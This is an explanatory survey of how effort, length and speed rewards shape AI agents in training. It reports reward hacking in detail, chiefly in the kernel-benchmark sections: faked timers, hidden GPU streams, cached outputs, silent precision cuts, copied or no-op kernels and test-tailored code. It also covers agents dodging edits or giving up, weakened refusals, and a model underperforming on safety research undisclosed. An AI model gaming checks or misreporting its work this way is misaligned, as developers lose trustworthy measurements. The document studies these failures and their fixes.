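Cursor's reason for the curve is that people notice extra effort more on an easy task than on a long one. Someone waiting for a one-line fix notices another minute, but after an hour they have probably moved on to something else. In roadworks, by contrast, another day of delay inconveniences drivers about as much on the hundredth day as on the first. Cognition calibrated SWE-check's latency penalty using data on how long its own users waited before switching away. But the last thousand tokens of a long job cost the developer about as much as the first thousand, and possibly more, so a penalty that flattens fits users' patience better than it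 fits computing costs.

The curve penalizes checks most heavily on small jobs. A test that takes half a unit of effort adds 0.10 to the penalty when the rest of the job takes one unit, but only about 0.001 when it takes 20. Small jobs can still need careful checking, because a one-line change to a payment system can do a lot of damage. Composer's penalty also counts tool outputs, so a long test log may add to the penalty along with the command that produced it.

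The shape of the curve also affects when quitting is attractive. Cursor describes the penalty as an addition to the reward and doesn't mention limiting it to successful runs. An agent at $x = 10$ that needs another 10 units to finish would add only 0.04 to its penalty, so it has little reason to stop halfway. Most of the saving comes from giving up immediately. The incentive to do that depends on how large the penalty is compared with the reward for success.

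### Charges for turns and tool calls

A penalty on the whole rollout gives the model little information about where it wasted effort. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) penalize individual turns instead. When training software-repair agents, they assign a length penalty of up to 0.5 to any turn, except the last, with a response of more than 2,048 tokens. They add this to any penalty for tool errors, cap the sum at 0.25, and subtract the result from the advantage of the tokens in that turn. An agent that takes a hundred short turns incurs no length penalty, so the penalty gives it little reason to quit, but the agent could also avoid the penalty by spreading its reasoning over more turns.

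Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another way to target a single turn in training. When the model makes a bad tool call among hundreds of good ones, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model to act, without the hint, more like it would have with the hint. In principle, a developer could use the same method to encourage an agent to run a test at the point where it should have run one.

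Counting tool calls carries a similar risk to counting tokens. *ASTRA* (2026) compared three rewards for tool-using agents, keeping the rest of the training set-up unchanged. A reward for recall, the share of the required work that the agent completed, made the number of turns grow rapidly until training collapsed. A reward for precision, which falls with each wrong or irrelevant call, made the number of turns drop sharply, which shows how discouraging waste can discourage work in general. Combining the two rewards kept the number of turns stable.

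Two other designs leave room for extra effort. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes only calls beyond a budget that grows with the task. With its standard settings, a task whose reference solution takes four calls has a budget of six, so the agent can make two extra calls to explore or check without penalty. This requires a reference solution, which a developer may not have for open-ended work. *SearchArt* (2026) gives the full reward when the number of turns, as a fraction of the maximum allowed, falls within a middle range, and less when a rollout stops too early. An agent inside that range gains nothing by using one fewer turn. But the developer has to know roughly how many turns a good search takes, and a range that suits most questions will be wrong for some.

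### Rewards for working in parallel

A token penalty still charges for work done in parallel. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) pays for elapsed time instead. Its reward at each step is

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{process}} + \beta\, h\!\left(\frac{T}{T_{\text{baseline}}}\right) + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{process}}$ covers things like correctly formatted tool calls, $r_{\text{perf}}$ is the reward for the task itself, $T$ is the time the rollout took, and $h$ falls as $T$ grows. The aim is to make the agent run tools side by side. As the formula stands, though, a rollout that gives up after a minute can still collect the speed reward. A road contractor earns its bonus only by opening the road, which works like a success gate.

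Elapsed time also depends on things outside the agent's control, such as a slow server. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* avoids this by counting steps along the longest branch of the work. A main agent can hand parts of a task to several sub-agents, and each stage counts as the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

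If the main agent takes one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps (1 + 30) instead of 53. In Kimi's internal tests, running sub-agents in parallel shortened running time by 80%. *Parason* (2026) similarly measures a single model's reasoning by the number of tokens on its longest branch.

A penalty that counts only the longest branch discourages checks less than a token penalty does. One sub-agent can test part of a program while another writes the next, and the testing adds to the penalty only if it takes longest. A final test of the whole program still counts in full because it has to wait until the program is finished, much as a contractor has to wait for concrete to harden before loading it.

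Agents don't necessarily learn to work in parallel on their own. Kimi's developers found that theirs tended to do everything with a single agent, so they added a reward for starting sub-agents. The main agent could hack this reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which a second reward, for finished subtasks, discouraged. The developers reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the agent learned only from its results on the task. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) also rewards making several tool calls in one round, but adds soft budgets for total tokens and tool costs, which discourage needless calls.

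Another option is to set a limit instead of a penalty. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* describes code-search models that can make up to eight tool calls at once but have only four turns, with the last reserved for the answer. Increasing simultaneous calls from four to eight cut the turns needed from six to four without reducing performance.

### When every rollout passes

When every rollout in a group passes, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and GRPO magnifies that difference by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

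Suppose four correct rollouts earn 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92 after a small length penalty. The table compares their advantages when their group also includes four failures and when it contains only these four.

| Reward | Advantage alongside four failures | Advantage when all four pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | +1.06 | +1.34 |
| 0.96 | +1.02 | +0.45 |
| 0.94 | +0.98 | −0.45 |
| 0.92 | +0.94 | −1.34 |

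In the mixed group, the update reinforces all four correct rollouts almost equally, and each failure gets −1.00. When all four pass, the longest gets −1.34, so the update discourages that correct solution more strongly than it discourages a wrong one in the mixed group.

Cursor leaves out the division for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The advantages in the all-pass group are then only +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, compared with about ±0.5 in the mixed group. Their effect can still add up over thousands of tasks if the shorter rollouts are usually the ones without a check.

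Kim and colleagues keep the division but discard every group in which all rollouts pass or all fail, so length counts only in mixed groups. Kimi's Toggle instead enforces the budget only on problems the model already solves fairly reliably. This protects the accuracy that the verifier measures, but length alone decides the update when every rollout passes. For an agent whose verifier misses important faults, Kim and colleagues' method looks safer, although checking for a hidden fault still uses extra tokens, which count against the agent in mixed groups.

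## What agents do when running time is the score

A length penalty rewards an agent for doing its own work quickly. Developers also reward agents for how fast the finished program runs. The two aims can conflict, because finding a faster program often takes a long search. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.9 billion tokens to speed up three small programs. When *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) added a length penalty to a reward for fast programs, the model learned within 10 training steps to answer without reasoning first, and its reward collapsed.

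A road bonus pays for fast building, so it is closer to a length penalty than to a reward for fast programs. Rewards for fast programs are still useful evidence, because developers have recorded in detail how agents raised their speed scores without doing the job properly. Most of these cases involve GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips and do the arithmetic inside AI models.

### How a kernel earns its score

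In a typical task, the agent gets a working program written with PyTorch, a standard library for AI, and has to write a faster version that gives the same output. The verifier runs both on random inputs, compares the outputs and times the new version. Baronio and colleagues use the score

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \dfrac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}} & \text{if the output is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

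A correct kernel that takes half the original time gets a reward of 2.3, and one that takes twice as long gets 0.8. A kernel gets nothing for speed unless its output is correct, so the reward is only as reliable as the verifier's comparison of outputs. The verifier can't require an exact match, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, accept any error below 0.001.

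Timing measurements are also noisy. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran the reference solutions to 740 tasks that involve speeding up ordinary software on four types of cloud machine. Only 461 met the benchmarks' own validity rules every time. GRPO can turn such noise into a strong training signal. If four identical kernels get measured speedups of 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the one with the highest measurement gets an advantage of +1.41 and the one with the lowest gets −1.41. Developers can reduce the problem by timing each kernel for longer, or by rewarding only milestones, such as a 20% speedup.

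### False timing and cheaper work

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write fast solutions and submit them for scoring on *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 kernel problems from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
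| Work hidden on another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reused outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The agent's code runs alongside the timer, so it can replace the function that reports elapsed time with one that returns a smaller number.

An agent can hide work from the timer because a graphics chip can process several queues of jobs, called streams, at once. The timer records when the main stream starts and finishes. If the agent puts the calculation on a second stream, the main one finishes almost immediately and the timer stops while the chip is still working.

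A program can reuse outputs because the benchmark runs each kernel 50 times per trial to get a reliable average time. It can do the calculation once, during the correctness check, and return the stored answer in the timed runs.

These three exploits produce false timings without making the program faster for a real user, and a better timer would show this. California's one-day bids were similar, since a firm could improve its score without building the road any sooner. Most of the remedies protect the measurement. Lin and colleagues forbid extra streams, check whether the timing functions have changed, and move the inputs to new memory addresses before each run.

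A road contractor can't tamper with the calendar, so most of these tricks have no equivalent in construction. An agent under a token penalty usually can't alter the token count either, but it may be able to move work to where the penalty doesn't apply.

Lower precision is a different problem, because the program actually runs faster. The task calls for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The agent calculates with 16-bit numbers, which hold about three, and converts the result to 32 bits. The output has the right format and is usually close to the right answer. But in 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 plus 1 is 2,048, so a long running total can stop growing, and a number much above 65,500 becomes infinite. A test with small inputs might miss both faults, and timing the program again wouldn't detect them.

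Lower precision is the exploit most like a hidden defect in a road, such as a concrete deck that a crew loaded too early. Both save time but cause trouble later, under conditions that the test didn't cover. Lower precision was also the most common exploit, accounting for 44% of those that Lin and colleagues caught.

Whether lower precision is a defect depends on what the user needs. Many AI models work well with 16-bit or smaller numbers. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision when the input and output formats match and the result stays within tight limits. For most problems, they set those limits by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs to estimate how much error to allow, then adding a 25% margin.

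A test with a looser error limit can miss lower precision. Rounding a number between 1 and 2 to 16 bits changes it by at most about 0.0005, which is within the 0.001 that Tehrani and colleagues accept. Lower precision isn't among the six kinds of exploit they list. It may not have occurred in their training, or their test could have missed it.

The 14.5% figure is a share of submissions, and one agent may have tried the same trick many times, so it doesn't show how many agents cheated. It also leaves out any exploit the checks missed. After each round, Lin and colleagues gave the accepted solutions to the next group of agents to build on, so an undetected exploit could have spread. They now require a person to review any solution before it becomes a baseline for scoring.

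Some of the exploits may have been accidents. In one case, the agent's program recorded a series of operations so that the chip could replay them quickly, but the recording left out the main calculation. The first pass produced the right answer, and the timed replays did nothing. Lin and colleagues describe this as a sophisticated exploit, although a programmer could easily make the same mistake. Reinforcement learning would favour such a program either way, because the reward depends only on the result and the measured time.

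### What training reinforced

The agents in SOL-ExecBench could see their scores and try again. Reinforcement learning goes further by making agents more likely to repeat a successful trick on later tasks.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for speed on 250 kernel tasks. In their first version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) moved work to extra streams that the timer did not wait for. The reported 18-fold speedup was entirely artificial. The researchers found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish.

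Li and colleagues missed another exploit, which outside users found after reading the code on GitHub. The program returned an object containing instructions for doing the calculation later instead of the result. The calculation ran only when the verifier compared the outputs, after the timer had stopped. The team now checks that the output is an ordinary block of numbers, already in memory, before stopping the timer.

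The model also learned to shrink the task, for example by processing a smaller batch of data than specified. This saves real time, but only by doing less work, like a contractor who builds a shorter road. Unlike lower precision, this should be easy to detect if the verifier checks the size of the output.

The paper reports an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 with the fixes in place. Some of the large gains were real. In one task, the original program did a full matrix multiplication with a matrix that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The model's version instead scaled each row of the other matrix, which gave the same answer 64 times faster.

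To catch new exploits, Li and colleagues have a second model examine the code whenever the reward jumps. They also limit how much any one result can affect training. These measures are well suited to false timing, which often produces huge apparent speedups. They are less likely to catch a kernel that runs 10% faster by using slightly less accurate arithmetic, because its score doesn't look unusual.

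Baronio and colleagues saw a simpler trick when they trained small models. The models copied the PyTorch program that they were supposed to replace with a new kernel. Some versions included a new kernel but switched to the PyTorch code if the kernel failed. A copy runs at the original speed, so it scores 1.3, while an honest attempt that fails scores zero.

This kind of exploit takes over when honest success is rare. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts: 15 honest failures and one copy. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the copy an advantage of +3.87, so the update strongly reinforces copying. If eight of the honest attempts instead succeed and run 1.5 times as fast as the original, each earns 1.8 and the copy's advantage drops to about +0.36, compared with +0.94 for each honest success. The update still reinforces copying a little, because seven attempts failed, but it reinforces the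 honest successes more.

This is one reason to be careful about starting with tasks that are too hard. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model and gave zero reward to copied code. The trained model produced a correct kernel on 82% of new tasks, up from 56%, and the average speed of its kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of PyTorch. These figures are based on the best result from 16 series of attempts at each task.

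The stronger model still found an easier way to earn reward. Many tasks involve several operations in a row, and the main gain comes from fusing them into one kernel so that the chip moves data to and from memory less often. The model fused only the easy operations and left the slowest one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The output was correct and the timing was accurate, but the program was hardly faster.

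Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this lazy optimization in *Dr. Kernel*. They tested AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training rewarded only correctness, on tasks with several operations. It produced a correct kernel at least as fast as the original on 30.6% of them, but only 9.2% of its kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast. Lazy optimization wastes training effort but is much less harmful than lower precision, because the user still gets a program that works.

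Rules against copying can also lead to new tricks. AutoTriton's training gave zero reward to code without the label that marks a custom kernel, but about 10% of its programs on single-operation tasks were still exploits, including some that defined a kernel with the right label and never used it. When Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5, some of its programs did the real work with the original code and then ran a custom kernel that added zero to the result or multiplied it by one.

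Tehrani and colleagues therefore check that the program can reach a custom kernel, and then ask another copy of GPT-5 to look for pointless kernels. With these checks, training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose less, from 14.8% to 21.8%, partly because the reward put more weight on correctness than on speed.

A fault in the verifier can also let incomplete work pass. Baronio and colleagues found that the benchmark KernelBench ran the original program first, then let the new kernel reuse the memory that held the correct answer. A kernel could calculate only part of the output, and the whole output would still look right. The kernel would really be faster, but anyone who used it elsewhere would get partly meaningless results. Running the new kernel first solved the problem.

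### Speedups above 1,000 times

Luo and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 write kernels for a 2026 competition. In some early runs, the reported speedup for one kernel exceeded 1,000x. The benchmark kept its inputs at the same memory addresses in every repeat, so an agent had written a program that saved the output and returned it whenever the same address came up. The program passed the correctness checks because the saved answer was right for that input.

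Luo and colleagues then changed every agent's instructions to ban this kind of storage. If a program has a legitimate reason to store results, the agent must report the program's speed with and without the stored results. The final version of that kernel was 93 times as fast as the PyTorch original.

But a huge speedup can be legitimate. The same project produced another kernel that was 1,101 times as fast as the original, and Luo and colleagues treat this one as genuine. It selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens in a text. If the text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the kernel selects them all and skips the scoring that the original program carries out. This applied to 69 of the 128 test cases. The kernel's selections also had to match the original's exactly.

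Both programs skip a calculation. The first reuses a saved output, which is right only if the input hasn't changed, while the second gives the right answer for any short text. A developer can tell them apart by changing the input's contents without changing its address.

The baseline also affects how large a speedup looks. In the competition's official evaluation, the kernel that was 93 times as fast as PyTorch was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer, a library already optimized by experts. That was still slightly better than the top published result in its category.

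### Speeding up ordinary software

Similar problems occur outside graphics chips. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined agents' attempts at GSO, a set of 102 tasks in making real software projects run faster. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were exploits, and exploits that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts. GPT-5 flagged the exploits by majority vote, and the researchers checked hundreds of them by hand.

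Some of the agents stored earlier results or tailored their code to the tests. Others deleted features, which really did make the software faster but also made it worse. The deletions would matter only to users who needed those features, and the tests might not cover them. The GSO leaderboard now includes a second score that penalizes detected exploits.

More recent models still do this. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 12 C programs they had deliberately made slow. They investigated the most suspicious speedups and found seven shortcuts, six by agents using GPT-5.5 and one by an agent using Kimi K2.6. The reported speedups reached 493 times. They discarded one result and reran the other six under stricter instructions, which gave speedups of 1.0 to 13.1 times.

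In one case, the agent studied how the test used the program and rewrote the code to suit the test. The stricter instructions rule out one way of doing this by requiring a dictionary to return the values stored in it, not work them out from the keys. If the test stores values that follow a pattern, a program can compute them without storing anything, but it would fail with real data.

Cui and colleagues point out that adapting a program to its expected use can be good engineering. They judge a gain by whether it survives when someone replaces the test data with equivalent data. They found no comparable shortcuts in the runs they examined from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. But only one expert reviewed the cases, and only suspicious ones, so the results don't show how often any model takes such shortcuts or support a reliable ranking.

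Some evidence suggests that newer models exploit tests more often. Cursor compared scores on SWE-bench Pro, a bug-fixing benchmark, under standard rules and under stricter ones. The gap was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 20.7 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. GPT models generally had smaller gaps. These tasks don't score program speed, so the comparison is better evidence of how the models treat tests in general than of the effect of rewarding speed.

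An agent can also damage a program without exploiting anything. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PerfAgent* that agents often test their changes on too few cases, so a faster program may fail on unusual inputs. Their system rebuilds the program after each submission, runs the existing tests that the change could affect, and sends any failures back to the agent. Of GSO's 102 tasks, 53 had a build error or a failed test in the first round. By the fifth round, 5 did, though some tasks had run out of budget by then. The average speedup rose from 2.5 to 6.4 times over the same rounds, so the extra testing did not prevent the agents from finding faster code.

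## What agents leave out when effort is penalised

An agent that uses fewer tokens may have dropped useless steps or useful checks, and the token count doesn't show which. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compare a model trained to be brief with one that wasn't. In these, a moderate length penalty on successful rollouts usually causes little loss of accuracy, and sometimes a gain. But most of the experiments measure only whether the final answer is right, which is the part of quality that a verifier already checks.

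### Search agents that stopped searching

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching the web. Their reward multiplies three numbers: correctness (1 or 0), a score for using few tool calls and one for using few tokens. Each efficiency score compares a rollout with the correct one in its group that used the fewest calls or tokens. If the fewest was 10 calls, a correct rollout with 15 calls gets a tool score of 0.76, and one with 20 gets 0.54.

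Xie and colleagues also trained one version without the correctness gate and another without the comparison to the cheapest rollout. The table gives each version's accuracy and average number of tool-call rounds on four sets of questions.

| Test | Full reward | No efficiency comparison | No correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 69.9%, 20.1 rounds | 64.1%, 25.4 rounds | 13.6%, 0.1 rounds |
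| XBench-DeepSearch | 77.0%, 10.9 rounds | 78.0%, 15.5 rounds | 44.0%, 1.4 rounds |
| BrowseComp | 32.8%, 47.2 rounds | 33.9%, 74.1 rounds | 0.7%, 0.2 rounds |
| HLE | 27.8%, 19.5 rounds | 28.3%, 31.1 rounds | 12.4%, 1.2 rounds |

Without the gate, the agent almost stopped searching. Xie and colleagues describe its answers as immediate and vacuous, but it still wrote about 4,200 tokens per question on GAIA. It was probably reasoning from memory instead of looking things up.

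With the gate in place, the efficiency comparison cut tool use by 21 to 37%. Accuracy was about a point lower on three of the tests, too little to mean much, and almost six points higher on GAIA, so the longer searches evidently contained a lot of waste.

The published formula has a flaw that wouldn't show up in these accuracy figures. If one correct rollout uses no tools, the lowest tool use is zero, and any rollout with even one call gets a tool score of practically zero. An agent that looked up the answer then earns no more than one that got it wrong, just because another rollout guessed correctly. This may be reasonable for a fact that the model reliably knows, but it also rewards lucky guesses.

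Other experiments with tool-using agents found similar waste. *Synthesize and Reward* reports that removing the penalty for calls beyond the budget caused an aggregate drop of about 9 points across three benchmarks. Another part of its reward measures how much of the reference solution the agent covered, which encourages extra calls because some of them might match. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), an agent that works with images averaged 3.11 calls per question when only the answer earned reward. Adding rewards for useful information and discouraging duplicate searches halved that to 1.55, with accuracy unchanged at about 70%.

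### Where shorter reasoning costs accuracy

Averages can hide large losses on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points with ThinkPrune's token limit. Most of that loss came from two sets of competition maths problems, where accuracy fell by about 12 points, and from programming, where it fell by 9.5. On graduate-level science questions it fell by less than one point. The original model wrote the most on the maths and programming tests, so a limit that suits ordinary questions can cut off the reasoning that hard ones need.

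The paper's own method, HMPO, shortened answers less and did much better. On a 35-billion-parameter model, it cut the length of programming answers by 49% without changing accuracy, even though the training used only maths problems. But accuracy on one of the maths competitions fell by about three points. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports that its method had the highest accuracy of those compared on science questions unlike its training data, with responses 51% shorter.

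*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) helps to explain these differences. It finds that length matters mainly on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On those questions, accuracy is highest near the average length of the correct answers and falls when the reasoning is much shorter or longer. A length penalty will therefore look harmless on a benchmark full of questions that the model always or never solves. The paper also finds that rewarding short answers could make a model's answers longer.

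### Which checks disappear

Length penalties seem to change how a model works as well as how many words it uses. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) counted phrases in the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training with a length penalty that adapts to each problem. Phrases that suggest backtracking, such as "wait" and "actually", fell from 34.9 to 13.3 per response. The count is a rough measure of backtracking, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

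Some of that backtracking was probably useless. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that accuracy falls as such phrases become more common, although this may just be because hard problems prompt more of them. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives better evidence because it removed the checks directly. Cutting everything after the first candidate answer shortened the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, by up to 30% but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. When rechecks were suppressed only if past results suggested they were unlikely to help, accuracy stayed about the same but less text was saved.

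It's hard to train a model to make that distinction. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that discourages double-checking after the model has reached the correct answer, and reports no loss in the model's ability to explore. During training, the developer has the answer key and can see where the correct answer first appears. In use, the model doesn't know whether its first answer is right, so if it had learned to stop there, it would also stop at wrong answers.

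Coding agents also run many checks that change nothing. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), 78 to 85% of repeated self-verification passes left the code as it was. Some of those passes may still have been useful, since a check that confirms correct code also leaves it unchanged. Better-targeted checks helped more. A search method that ran each attempted reproduction of a bug on both the original and the repaired code resolved 52.8% of the issues. A control that took eight samples resolved 46.8% and used more than twice as many steps.

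An agent can also learn to perform checks for show, and a penalty on wasted effort can discourage this. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) used a language model to judge parts of a coding agent's work. Without a penalty for repeated commands, the agent learned to satisfy the judge by doing things like printing text or rereading the same file. Repeated commands rose by 67% compared with the untrained model and contributed little to the solutions.

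There is less evidence on whether length penalties make agents write fewer tests. Ruan and colleagues trained software-repair agents with and without a length penalty, but they measured only whether the finished patches passed the verifier's tests. Their full method had a higher success rate than the baselines, but it also changed several things besides the length penalty.

Some developers explicitly ask for fewer test runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes guidelines telling agents to run each validation command only once for each version of the code. This makes sense for a test that always gives the same result. But if a bug appears in one run out of ten, a single run misses it 90% of the time, while ten runs miss it only 35% of the time. A developer could measure the effect of an effort penalty by counting the tests an agent writes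 and runs with and without it, then using held-out checks to look for faults. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

### Refusals and readable reasoning

Training on maths problems doesn't test whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several models altered to give shorter answers with the originals in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to meet a length target, and the preference method trains it on pairs of answers in which the better one is also shorter.

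| Version | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmful agent tasks completed | Admits a question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| L1, exact target | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% |
| Told to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Preference method | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% |

The ten-point fall in safe responses is too large to be chance, since the test has 400 prompts. The rise in harmful agent tasks is less certain because that test has only 176 prompts, all variations on 44 tasks. The effects also differ between models. With L1, one 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses hardly changed, but the share of unanswerable questions it recognised fell from 51% to about 35%.

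The length target may not be the cause, though. Zeng and colleagues compared the L1 models with the originals, not with models given the same training without the target, and earlier work they cite found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise also lowered its share of safe responses, but its responses to those prompts became longer, perhaps because refusals are usually short. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) offers some support for a link between low effort and weaker safety. It found that models trained on effort-minimising patterns of reasoning had more overlap between the parts of the network used for reasoning and those used for safety.

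Developers also read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did, and shorter reasoning could leave more out. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three methods to encourage shorter reasoning. They then gave the models unrelated tasks, such as predicting diabetes from a patient's records.

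One test measured how much a model's reasoning helped an observer predict its answer to a similar case. The trained models' reasoning helped significantly less than the original models' in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent, which a score on maths problems would not show. One original model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose.

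In another test, a monitor had to tell from the reasoning whether a hint, such as the user's opinion, had changed the answer. The models with shortened reasoning did about as well as the originals except under very heavy compression. In one case, reasoning that was 65% shorter made the model slightly easier to predict. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also used the original models for comparison, so some of the inconsistency may come from the additional maths training rather than the length pressure.

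### What Cursor saw in Composer

Cursor's reports on Composer are useful because they describe a product that people use for real work, but they don't isolate the effect of rewarding speed. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model started to write long chains of reasoning in code comments during training, or used none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor added rewards for behaviour when it saw such problems. It also penalised the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

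Composer's length penalty could have encouraged all of these habits. If a token of thinking is penalised more than a token in an edit, moving the reasoning into comments reduces the penalty. A single terminal command can replace several tool calls, and marking a to-do item as done may take a call of its own. But Cursor doesn't attribute any of them to the length penalty, and it doesn't publish the penalty's weights, which would show whether moving the reasoning reduced it. The model may have used the terminal instead of other tools simply because a terminal can do almost everything.

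*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on live use, with users' reactions to its work as the reward. This lets the company release a new version as often as every five hours. The paper also explains what caused two problems in the training. In one, Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

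Suppose a good result earns +1, a bad one earns −1, and the agent succeeds on 20% of a certain kind of task. Honest attempts then earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely. Examples with broken calls are missing from the data, so training never discourages those calls, and they make up a growing share of what the agent does. A road agency would have the same problem if it threw out every damaged concrete sample, since a contractor with weak concrete could gain by damaging its samples. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative.

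The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, so simply penalising questions would have been a poor solution. But Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nothing had changed. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, although it hasn't published the new formula.

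Neither flaw required a reward for speed. Both are evidence that rewards in general can teach an agent to avoid any task where it expects to do badly. A length penalty could make this worse, since a broken call or a question also ends the work sooner. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it, but the company did not find the exact cause or trace the problem to efficiency rewards.

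The live training also made Cursor's agent faster without any visible loss of quality. In tests comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, latency fell by 10.3%, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The figure for kept edits is the least convincing of the three, because an agent that avoids risky edits will have a larger share of its edits kept. The drop in dissatisfied messages makes that explanation less likely, since users would presumably complain about an agent that kept putting off the work. But users can be satisfied with code that contains a hidden fault, and Cursor doesn't report whether faults turned up in the edits later.

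### Stopping early near a limit

Agents can also cut their work short because of a token limit, or because they wrongly expect to reach one. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed up to 4,095 moves. Every solution fitted within the models' limits, but the models sometimes gave up and claimed the task was too long. The researchers call this "context anxiety". It accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 11% of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

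Attempts that showed this worry were 15% less accurate, after adjusting for the model and the size of the puzzle. The models also overestimated how many tokens they needed by about 24% in those attempts, but underestimated by 19% in the others. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the overestimates cause models to give up. But they asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so a model that had just written that the task was too long may have given a high estimate to match. Training on successful solutions that didn't express this worry cut the behaviour by more than half, which suggests that it's a habit rather than a limit on the models' ability.

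In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) studied newer models on longer jobs. The agents could replace parts of their history with summaries to make room for more work. In one test, each agent had a limit of 64,000 tokens and got a warning when it came close. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded by giving an answer and stopping, while the other three models mostly wrote a summary and carried on. Under tight limits, Opus also scored lower than it did when the software made the summaries automatically.

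Some models summarised long before they had to. When not told to wait until they had used 85% of their token limit, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary at 29% of a 128,000-token limit, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 40% of a 256,000-token limit. With limits of 128,000 tokens or more, both scored about 8 points lower than with automatic summaries. Devoto and colleagues suggest that length penalties may be responsible, because Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long rollouts in training.

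They didn't test this, and there are reasons to be cautious. The questions came from a set of 90, so 8 points is only about seven questions. Opus summarised even earlier, at 16% of a 128,000-token limit, with no comparable loss. Managing its own history also helped Kimi K3 when space was short. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, this cut the text it had to process by 41%, and its score rose slightly, from 41% to 43%.

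### Twice the code changes, no more reversions

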